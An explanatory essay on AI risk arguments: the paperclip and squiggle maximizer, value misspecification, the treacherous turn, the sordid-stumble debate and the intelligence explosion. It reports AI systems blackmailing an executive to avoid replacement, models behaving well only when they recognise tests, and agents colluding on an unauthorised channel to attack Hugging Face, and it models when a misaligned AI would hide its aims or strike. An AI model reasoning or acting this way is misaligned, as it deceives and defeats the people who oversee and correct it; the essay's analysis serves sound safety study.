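Bostrom used the example twice in 2003, for different purposes. He first used it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He thought that a superintelligence could be content to serve humanity and never wish to rebel. He also thought that its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", which explicitly states the arbitrary-goal reading.

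He returned to paperclips when he discussed how people might fail to give a superintelligence the goal of philanthropy. Its creators might build it to serve only a small group. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might design its goal system so badly that its goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

The programmers in this passage mean well, and nobody orders any paperclips. The AI ends up building the factories because of a mistake in its goal system. Bostrom did not describe the mistake, but it could be as small as a flipped sign that makes a chess program search for losing moves. As in the learned-goal reading, the builders were aiming at something else, but here they design the goal system themselves. The error is therefore in their own work, and another programmer could in principle find it.

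Bostrom ended the paragraph with a warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". A wish needs somebody to make it, so a reader who remembered this line better than the part about the programmers would come away with something like the Midas story. But Bostrom was not picturing a machine too simple-minded to understand people, since earlier in the paper he had suggested having the superintelligence work out what people really intended by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm.

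The version in which people tell the AI to make paperclips dates from 2014. In *Superintelligence*, the AI's designers build it to manage production in a factory and give it the final goal of maximizing the output of paperclips. Bostrom used the case to illustrate what he called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI fills the reachable universe with equipment for pursuing a goal that looked harmless. The AI is no less intelligent in this version than before. In the same chapter, he described an AI that has the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. He wrote that it may know its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

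Bostrom told journalists much the same story. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), he described what could go wrong "if you give an artificial intelligence an explicit goal" such as maximizing the number of paperclips. People who picture a factory and a careless instruction are therefore accurately remembering his later version, which reached far more readers than a conference paper.

Retellings often add to the story. On Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker's website, a review of the book blames a factory manager who "didn't hire a philosopher" to think through the goal in his automation system. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the AI begins by collecting paperclips, goes on to buy and steal them, and may end by making the whole Earth into a factory. The article attributes this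 to a harmless goal and "bad programming". It also attributes to Bostrom the view that the danger comes from a powerful agent that "lacks common sense".

Saying that the AI lacks common sense is misleading. It does lack common sense in the sense of caring about the things that people take for granted. But it needs to know a great deal about what people want and how they will react, because otherwise it could hardly deceive or outmanoeuvre them. Readers who take the phrase to mean that the AI lacks this knowledge imagine a machine that is brilliant at engineering but hopeless with people, and they are right to find that hard to believe.

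### Yudkowsky's corrections

For years Yudkowsky used the example without saying how the AI got its goal. In 2016 he sent the economist Bryan Caplan a list of claims about AI risk and asked which ones Caplan denied. In that list, reproduced in Caplan (2016), he used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate instrumental convergence, which holds however the AI got its goal.

In December 2018 he said on Twitter that the story had always been about "utter alignment failure". In his version, the builders lose control so completely that the AI's utility function might as well be random from a human point of view, and tiny molecular structures that look like paperclips happen to be the most efficient way to satisfy it. He complained again in October 2022. When people replied with the usual interpretation, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said the lesson they drew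 was "false and not valuable".

He has also described how he thinks such an AI could come about. A company tries to teach its research AI something reasonable, perhaps to obey orders safely. The AI consists of neural networks that partly modify themselves, so nobody can read its preferences. It misbehaves at times, and the programmers fix only the problems they can see. Eventually it seems to understand what they want, and they scale it up. By then it can predict which answers will please them, and it has plans of its own. Its final utility function grows out of something once related to a reward counter on a computer chip, and the best use of matter under that function might be a molecule shaped like a paperclip. "It does not come from a paperclip factory AI," he wrote, calling that "a silly idea" and a distortion of the original.

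This account mentions TensorFlow, machine-learning software that Google released in 2015, so he wrote it at least twelve years after the Extropians message. It clearly states the learned-goal reading. But when Yudkowsky summarized the story's original meaning, he gave the arbitrary-goal reading, which doesn't depend on how the AI acquired its goal. He explained that handing the future to just any superintelligence is a bad idea because the outcome it ranks highest may be one that even a very broad-minded person would find almost worthless.

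The summary fits his messages of 2003 and 2004 much better than the detailed account does, because both messages are about a mind that wants paperclips and neither describes training that went wrong. He may still have had such training in mind. By 2008 he had published a related example, in which an AI learns to recognize human happiness by smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. This shows that he was thinking about goals that training gets wrong, but not that the paperclips began as an example of one.

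His complaint about the factory is correct for his own early messages and for Bostrom's 2003 paper. It is unfair to people who learned the story from *Superintelligence*, which does include the factory. The evidence found so far doesn't support the stronger claim that inner misalignment was the original lesson. The term came into use only around 2019, although the idea could be older.

### From paperclips to squiggles

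Alignment Forum editors took up the correction, and by 5 April 2023 the forum's entry on the subject was titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A squiggle is a meaningless molecule-sized shape, and the new name was meant to stop people from thinking of literal paperclips. According to a historical note, many people had taken the story to be about an AI told to make paperclips.

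The edit history of the LessWrong entry shows that the example's origin was unsettled. The entry first credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list. Its historical note at first stated as fact that the intended lesson was inner misalignment. An editor later changed the note to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this, which is all the evidence supports.

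Some forum users objected to the new name, arguing mainly that an AI told to make paperclips and an AI whose training went wrong are two different ideas, despite their common origin. Renaming the entry also relabelled older posts whose writers had been discussing paperclips in the ordinary sense. One user defended the factory version as a good story for beginners, even though nobody expects it to happen. Others asked why anyone should expect molecular squiggles in particular.

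The first complaint is hard to answer, because the editors changed the name but left much of the description alone. The Alignment Forum entry still explains how the AI would improve itself to accumulate more paperclips. Its advice about programming human values into an AI suits a goal that developers write themselves, but is little help when training produces a goal they never chose. "Squiggle maximizer" is a useful name for the reading in which the AI learns its goal, but it works better as the name of a second thought experiment than as a new name for the first.

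### Machines that understand what people mean

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly. Critics of MIRI thought this refuted much of what its researchers had written. For example, GPT-4 would not make the mistake described in one of Yudkowsky's essays, in which a person wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building and the magic that grants the wish throws her out of it.

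Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. They said the difficulty was getting it to care about those values. A MIRI research agenda had illustrated the difference with an example from evolution. People understand that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it leads to children, but learning this doesn't make them disapprove of contraception. Similarly, an AI might understand what its designers intended without being moved to do it.

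Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted this reply but thought it left out half of what MIRI used to say. Somebody has to specify a goal worth caring about, as well as make an AI care about it. Specifying one requires a function that can tell good outcomes from bad, in a form that people can inspect and a machine can use. MIRI's researchers called this the value identification problem and had often described it as hard.

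His best evidence is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares used Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom causes the flood by faithfully pursuing that flawed objective.

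Barnett argued that GPT-4 had brought a solution to this problem much closer. If a model can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and will state its judgement when asked, developers could use a later version of it as the function they need. He concluded that one of the two problems MIRI had expected to be hard now looked easier, so its researchers ought to be somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that an AI which maximized such a function would be easy to build.

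He also suggested why they had expected otherwise. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". On that view, machines would learn to understand language only just before they became too powerful to control, so nobody would have time to use that ability. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good at language so early.

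Barnett's case about what MIRI used to say is strong, because the quotations cover both problems. His practical conclusion is weaker, since a model that judges plans reliably in conversation may fail when an AI searches for plans it will approve. Suppose that, for every million plans it is shown, the model wrongly approves one terrible plan. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly be safe. An AI that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand terrible ones that the model approves, and if some of these also score best on the AI's other criteria, it will pick one of them.

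Barnett anticipated an objection like this. He replied that MIRI's own essays had described the problem as capturing the judgements in an ordinary person's head, so it was unreasonable to demand more now that a model could judge about as well as an ordinary person. This is a fair answer on whether MIRI should admit a mistake, but it doesn't establish that ordinary human judgement is good enough when a superintelligence is searching for ways around it.

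The instructed-goal reading of the paperclip story fits language models badly. Barnett later restated his argument to stress that these models act on what users intend, as well as understanding it. The factory owner who typed a careless order into one would probably get a reasonable production plan. The learned-goal reading is harder to test this way, because a system with some other goal could also behave helpfully as long as doing so served that goal.

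### Whether training could produce a worthless goal

Yudkowsky's account explains how developers could end up with a goal they didn't choose, but an unintended goal need not be as empty as paperclips. In *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to expect a goal that empty. His first premise is that as AIs become more intelligent, they represent the world in a more compressed form, as a physicist does when replacing a long table of measurements with one equation. His second premise is that the simplest possible goals look like squiggle maximization, because each squiggle counts on its own, wherever and whenever it exists. If the pressure towards compression applies to goals as well as knowledge, a very intelligent AI's goals will tend towards squiggles.

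Readers of the essay mostly objected to that last step. They argued that someone who learns chemistry can redescribe "water" as H₂O and want as much of it as before, so better knowledge may restate a goal without making it simpler. Ngo answered that goals and beliefs are not clearly separate. For a person, wanting something is often much like holding a deep belief that it would be good, and people try to simplify their moral views in roughly the way they simplify their other views.

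Another reader pointed out that more intelligent organisms have more complicated goals, not simpler ones. A dog's goals are more complicated than a single-celled paramecium's, and a human's are more complicated than a dog's. A great mathematician may understand calculus more compactly than a student does, but he also wants to prove theorems that the student can't understand. Compression may therefore simplify each goal while intelligence adds new ones. I think this is the better argument, and it at least means that Ngo's conclusion needs evidence from actual AI systems.

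In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky said that the squiggles' size and simplicity were unimportant, and that an AI might just as well fill the universe with giant mechanical clocks. He still thought small objects were a reasonable guess. If every object scores one point, a kilogram of metal yields a thousand points as one-gram paperclips and 10²¹ points as paperclips weighing a billionth of a billionth of a gram. But his argument required only that the result be worthless, and he said that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be no better.

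When Ngo asked for a number, Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said he had never considered the question before and might be off by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. Changing the odds by a factor of ten gives a range from about 3% to 77%. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if AIs' goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Squiggles are his example of a bad outcome, not a confident forecast, so Ngo's argument could be wrong without much affecting Yudkowsky's.

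### The goblins

In April 2026 the public learned of a real case in which training had given a model a pointless habit. Wired reported that OpenAI had instructed its newest model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive joked in response that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". The company published an explanation the next day.

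OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

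OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. When its researchers compared answers to the same problems, this reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Nobody had intended this. Mentions of the creatures rose during training with the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit grew stronger because some of the model's answers with goblins went into later training data, which made the model more likely to mention them.

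*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post from the following week, calls this the cleanest evidence yet for the mechanics behind the paperclip argument. Developers rewarded one thing, the model learned something else that happened to go with it, and that behavior spread to situations where the reward had never applied. The post uses the episode to sidestep an objection by the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that a paperclip AI would hesitate to build a more powerful successor because it might not be able to control it. The goblins spread without any such decision, so his objection doesn't apply to them.

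The comparison fits the training. The reward for playfulness also rewarded mentions of goblins, which is outer misalignment on a small scale. The spread to other personalities is closer to the learned-goal reading, since OpenAI never applied the reward there. But a habit of mentioning goblins is very different from a goal of maximizing them. A model with that goal would steer conversations towards goblins, or look for ways around an instruction to leave them out, and OpenAI reported no such behavior. The post acknowledges that the catastrophic story also needs an agent that plans and gathers resources. But its claim that Bostrom's premises "were never really about intelligence" goes too far, since his AI is dangerous because it is intelligent enough to defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

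OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. The instruction not to mention goblins, which the post describes as the fix, was a stopgap for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. Even so, the company had needed months to explain a habit that a simple text search could detect. As the post points out, most side effects of training won't come with a word to search for. A slight change in how often a model uses its tools, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to notice.

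## The treacherous turn: good behaviour as a strategy

OpenAI needed months to trace the goblins, even though the model wasn't trying to hide them. The treacherous turn is about an AI that deliberately hides its goals.

### Smarter means safer

Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that also circulates on its own as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He first imagines a history of the coming decades in which AI systems start driving trains and cars, and then military vehicles. They mostly work well, but now and then a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Each time, investigators find that the AI misjudged the situation. Some people call for tighter oversight and others for smarter systems. As the systems get smarter, the accidents become rarer. A few people keep predicting catastrophes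 that don't happen. From years of statistics, the public concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

Researchers in a laboratory then test a general AI in a sealed environment, and it behaves better each time they raise its intelligence. After some further adjustments, its test results are as good as they could be. By now large industries have money at stake and some scientists have worked towards this all their lives, so nobody is going to stop, and the researchers let the AI out.

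Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The people in the story heed the evidence, and their statistics are correct, but those statistics come from machines whose accidents were mistakes. More intelligence prevents mistakes, but it doesn't make a machine with bad aims any safer.

By his definition, an AI makes a treacherous turn if it cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. It forms a *singleton*, a single power that nobody can challenge, and begins to reshape the world to suit its final goals. Retellings often leave out the increase in cooperation. Researchers would hope to see steady improvement from a good AI, but a bad one that was learning what they hoped for would show it too.

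*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the treacherous turn to *King Lear*. Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. The two eldest flatter him and get the whole kingdom, then take away his followers and leave him out in a storm. The youngest answers honestly and gets nothing. Lear's test rewarded flattery and punished honesty, and training can have the same fault if the people grading an AI's answers prefer the ones that sound most devoted. The AI would have a much harder job than the daughters, who only had to keep up the act for one scene.

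### Malfunctions, changed goals and lies

An AI that makes a treacherous turn is doing what it meant to do, unlike a self-driving truck that swerves into oncoming traffic by mistake. Engineering that makes a system better at carrying out its aims would help prevent the truck's mistake, but it would only make the treacherous AI more effective.

The AI's goal doesn't change at the treacherous turn. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, describe such an AI as lacking durable values, because it stops acting in ways that people find desirable. This description is confusing, because only the AI's behaviour changes, and it needs very durable values to carry out a plan that may take years. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, warns against confusing the concept with a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's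 abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. A sharp left turn could happen without the AI having planned it.

Lying is much more common than treachery on this scale. *Treacherous turns in the wild*, a forum post, quotes researchers whose negotiating programs learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had designed the programs to deceive. The bluff served only a single bargain, whereas an AI planning a treacherous turn has to mislead people about what it wants until they can no longer stop it.

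An AI may have nothing to lie about for much of the time before it turns on people. In another version of Bostrom's story about an AI that makes people happy by putting electrodes in their brains, the AI wants to please its project's sponsor. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, and it does these things sincerely. A perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong until the AI becomes clever enough to think of the electrodes. If it is already too strong to stop by then, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it hides the idea until it is.

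Bostrom also describes an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might break down on purpose in an interesting way. The engineers would study the failure, believe they had learned something, and trust the successor more. He uses the example to warn that nobody can list every strategy a very clever AI might think of. The example also creates a problem for his theory, because if good behaviour and failures can both be part of the plan, no behaviour before the final attack could count against the theory. Anyone who takes it seriously therefore needs some other kind of evidence.

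### When an AI would stop cooperating

The forum entry gives two thresholds at which cooperation could stop being worthwhile for an AI. The AI has reason to trade with people until it can take what it wants by force, and it has reason to seem friendly until it can resist being switched off.

A simple rule makes this more exact. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts openly against its developers, *W* the value it places on winning, *L* the value of a failed attempt and *C* the value of continuing to cooperate. An AI that maximizes expected utility acts when

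$$pW+(1-p)L>C$$

Suppose the AI values a successful takeover (*W*) at 100, a failed one (*L*) at 0 and continued cooperation (*C*) at 40. It attacks once its chance of success (*p*) passes 0.4, so a rise from 39% to 41% is enough to switch it from cooperating to attacking, with no change in its goals.

The developers can move this threshold. If they make failure bad enough for the AI to lower *L* to −100, it needs a 70% chance of success. If *L* stays at 0 but they give a cooperative AI enough of what it wants to raise *C* to 70, it also needs a 70% chance. If the AI finds out that they are about to retrain it to want something else, *C* might fall to 5, and then a 5% chance is enough.

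At first glance, a paperclip maximizer that values every clip equally seems a poor fit for the treacherous turn, because it would gamble on even a minute chance of conquering the Earth. An AI that reckless would make some hopeless attempt almost at once, and its developers would notice.

The AI has a reason to hold back only because it can attack later, so *C* has to include the value of waiting. In the example with a *W* of 100, an AI with a 50% chance of success today expects 50 from acting now. If it waits a year, its chance rises to 90%, but there is a 20% risk that the developers replace it first and leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, so it waits. If the risk of replacement is 50%, waiting is worth only 45, and it attacks now. Developers who replace their models often may therefore push a treacherous AI into acting early, when it is more likely to fail.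 Frequent replacement doesn't have this effect if the AI expects its successor to share its goals, as in Bostrom's example of the deliberate breakdown.

The rule assumes that the AI cares about results far beyond its current task and that its goals will survive any retraining while it waits. The AI must also be able to estimate its chance of success without trying anything that would alert its developers, and it must want something it can't get by cooperating. The argument from instrumental convergence is meant to explain why it would want such a thing. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no memory of it may meet none of these conditions. An AI agent that works on a project for weeks, with notes to itself and copies running in parallel, comes closer to meeting them.

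### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the developers think there is a 30% chance that their AI is misaligned. They run 300 trials, each of which gives it an opportunity to misbehave, and it behaves perfectly in all of them. An aligned AI would always do so. A misaligned one slips with some probability *s* in each trial, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is misaligned after *n* clean trials is

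$$P=\frac{0.3\,(1-s)^n}{0.3\,(1-s)^n+0.7}$$

If a misaligned AI slips in 1% of trials, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without slipping. After 300 clean trials, the developers can then lower their estimate of the chance that the AI is misaligned from 30% to about 2%. If a misaligned AI never slips, *s* is 0 and the estimate stays at 30%. The developers see the same 300 results either way, so how much they have learned depends on the slip rate *s*, which they can't determine from clean trials.

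They might assume, as a compromise, that half of all misaligned AIs slip 1% of the time and half never do. The trials then lower the estimate to about 18%. Another million trials would hardly lower it further, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from AIs that never slip.

The researchers in Bostrom's story made "further adjustments" before their final tests, which makes the results even less informative. When developers catch an AI misbehaving and retrain it, they may correct its goal, or they may only teach it to recognise the situations in which they catch it. In the second case they have lowered *s* without changing the goal, so later trials will look better but provide weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

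### The sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source project OpenCog, thinks that an AI with bad values would reveal them early and often. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think one especially likely. He complains that Bostrom repeatedly treats what is possible as probable. He argues that the AIs people build won't be random picks from all possible minds, because people will have taught them and worked with them.

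In a 2015 essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he gave a reason to expect an early slip. He considers an AI that has little computing power to spare and grows from below human intelligence to the human level while people consistently teach it human values in real situations. He argues that such an AI will very likely come to hold those values, because holding them is much simpler than faking them. Human values consist of many judgements that depend on one another, and keeping many connected lies consistent quickly gets complicated. Similarly, people who live for years in a foreign culture often adopt its ways sincerely rather than keep pretending.

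Goertzel acknowledges that this may be truer of some AI designs than others. In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he calls the idea "far from definitively proven".

Part of his inspiration was Richard Loosemore's argument about an AI with the goal of making people happy. Loosemore asked why an AI that would put everyone on a dopamine drip, while fully understanding that nobody meant this, had not ignored what people meant all along. By the same logic, it should have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine that ignores the meaning of its instructions at random. It works less well against Bostrom's sponsor example, in which the AI does everything right for years because this pleases the sponsor, then turns to electrodes because they please him more.

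Baum and colleagues named Goertzel's view the "sordid stumble", which they define as the claim that an AI without desirable values will reveal this before it can deceive people about it. They also break the treacherous turn into stages. At first, a simple AI does what people like because its tasks are too simple for its values to matter. A more intelligent AI then realises that its values differ from people's, that showing this would get it reprogrammed, and that it can pretend to share their values. Only a much more intelligent AI can take control. Goertzel objects to the middle stage. He expects the AI to do something people dislike before it has learned that they dislike it or how to pretend.

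Baum and colleagues found the stumble far more plausible and gave it a weight of 0.9, against 0.1 for the turn. They pointed out that the AIs of their day could already recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They then put the dispute into a larger model of the risk, in which human control fails with probability 0.6 if Bostrom is right about deception and 0.5 if Goertzel is. After adding estimates for two other disagreements and assuming that a self-improving AI gets built, they arrived at a 25% chance of catastrophe. The question of deception has little effect on this result, which rises to about 30% if Bostrom is assumed to be right on that question alone and stays at 25% if Goertzel is. They had little confidence in any of these numbers and offered them mainly as an illustration.

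If one misaligned AI in ten never slips, and the other nine slip 1% of the time, 300 trials without a slip lower the estimated chance that an AI is misaligned from 30% to about 6%. More trials can't bring it below about 4%. So even people who favour Goertzel by nine to one should think there is a serious chance that an AI with a perfect record is misaligned.

Goertzel's best point is that an AI that had to learn from experience what people object to would first have to do objectionable things. Bostrom's AI, developed in a sealed environment, could well have gone through such a period. But a modern language model learns a great deal about what people disapprove of, and how liars get caught, from an enormous body of human writing before anyone gives it a task.

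Goertzel's claim that faking values is harder than having them is weaker. A human liar has to keep many false statements consistent, but an AI with other aims could follow a single policy of doing whatever its developers would approve of for the time being. It has to be able to work out what they would approve of anyway to be useful to them, so the pretence adds one step of reasoning and the need to notice when the policy should end. Whether training would favour such an AI over one that actually holds the values depends on the training methods, and neither Bostrom nor Goertzel had systems on which to test this.

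### Hearts and crystals

Goertzel suggested studying the matter with simulations and with AIs below human level. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, made an early attempt in *A toy model of the treacherous turn*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had proposed building toy versions of the common arguments about AI so that people could examine them without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness".

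Armstrong illustrated the treacherous turn with a small game world that looks like Zelda. An agent called L wants hearts, and a Shopkeeper wants crystals. L can pick up crystals and drop them into a hole beside the Shopkeeper, who has a machine that makes hearts and can reward L with them. L values crystals only as a way to get hearts. As long as the Shopkeeper controls the machine, L has good reason to deliver crystals, and anyone watching might think that L wanted the Shopkeeper to have them. If L found a way to get the hearts without the Shopkeeper, it would have no further reason to deliver crystals.

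This made the argument easy to discuss, because nobody had to ask whether L was conscious or resented its work. But it couldn't provide evidence about real AIs, because Armstrong chose L's goals and abilities.

*A gym gridworld environment for the treacherous turn* later turned the model into a program in which a learning agent could play L's part. Its introduction uses "the conception of deception" for the moment when an AI realises that it has to begin by behaving well. An agent that learns only by trial and error will have trouble reaching this moment unobserved, because it has to attack the Shopkeeper too early, probably many times, to learn that doing so is a mistake. Anyone watching will see these attacks, which are a sordid stumble. To make a treacherous turn without stumbling first, L would need a model of its world good enough to predict the Shopkeeper's reaction without provoking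 it.

### Programs that recognise a test

*Treacherous turns in the wild* also recounts an older case from research on digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, wanted to prevent mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The population still sped up, because the programs had evolved to respond to the test conditions and stop copying themselves during the test. When he made the test look like their usual surroundings, they evolved to only sometimes do the things that sped up copying, so some passed by luck.

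These programs couldn't plan anything, so this wasn't a treacherous turn in Bostrom's sense. Ofria's test removed every program that showed its speed, which left only those that happened not to show it. But the case does count against Goertzel's claim that faking takes a lot of computing power, because even a program far simpler than an insect can fake its way through a test that is easy to recognise.

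Language models can also recognise tests, and several studies since 2025 have found that this affects their behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) described a fictional scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was probably being tested. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI trained models not to break rules covertly. The training greatly reduced the behaviour, but the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that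 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose a misaligned model slips 1% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it and never when it thinks somebody is. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it slips in only 0.1% of trials. After 300 trials without a slip, the developers' estimate of the chance that the model is misaligned falls from 30% to 24%, rather than to the 2% they would have expected.

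A model planning a treacherous turn would be expected to behave better under observation, but a model could also do this without any long-term plan. Drivers slow down for speed cameras just to avoid a fine. A model may have learned what testers reward, or it may treat an obvious test as fiction and play the part it thinks the author wants. Anthropic's comparison has another weakness, because the runs in which Claude believed the scenario was real may also have differed from the others in other ways.

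*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that current systems can already deceive, understand their circumstances and plan, which are the building blocks of a treacherous turn. These findings support the part about understanding circumstances, but they don't show a model keeping one hidden aim from month to month. They also only partly fit Goertzel's idea of a sordid stumble. The researchers did catch the models, as he would expect, but often because the models wrote down their suspicion that they were being tested. A model that left this suspicion out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

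### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

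This has some of the features of a treacherous turn. The agents acted against the wishes of the people in charge, used a channel they weren't supposed to have, and did damage outside the laboratory. But Bostrom's AI strikes when it is strong enough to win for good, whereas these agents attacked a company that noticed within days. Nothing in METR's main findings suggests that they had been behaving well in order to earn an opportunity, or that they wanted power over anyone. If METR is right about the motive, their goal was tied to a test that would soon be over. Such an agent has little to gain from cooperating after the test ends and little to lose if an attack fails, so under the decision rule it would act even with a poor chance of success.

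The sordid stumble is the closer match, since the agents revealed that something was badly wrong with them long before they were strong enough to take over, and OpenAI had time to respond. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The incident fits less well with the comfortable version of Goertzel's view, in which people are smarter than the AI and see through it. The victim detected the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the agents had already built up a large correspondence that was never supposed to exist. Baum and colleagues noted in 2017 that an AI with little skill at deception can still succeed if people aren't trying hard to notice.

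## Sudden takeover: the intelligence explosion and nanotechnology

In the classic takeover stories, people don't get the time to respond that they had after the attack on Hugging Face. These stories assume that an intelligence explosion could take an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or hours, and that the AI could then gain power over the physical world almost as fast, usually through nanotechnology.

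### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued that there would be an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

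Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the one before, as Good said it would, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and imagined startled researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

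Vinge also distinguished between a mind that is faster than a human one and a mind that is better. A mind running at a million times human speed would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Vinge used this example to argue against Eric Drexler, the American engineer who had popularised nanotechnology and who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. But Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve very much. He suggested that a dog's mind could run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

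### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned Good's argument into an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power (the skilled effort going into improving the system), and *R* is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so *O* grows as *I* grows.

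The simplest way to represent this is to set *O* equal to *I*. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 per year. If recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes *dI/dt = I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out, and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 1/*I*, then *dI/dt = I*², and *I* reaches infinity after one year.

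| Recalcitrance | *I* after 6 months | *I* after 11 months | *I* after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Constant | 1.6 | 2.5 | 148 |
| Falls as intelligence rises | 2 | 12 | no finite value |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so in the last case something outside the equation has to stop the growth. The early figures in the table are also a poor guide to later growth. After six months, the three systems are still fairly close together, although one is about to explode and another never will.

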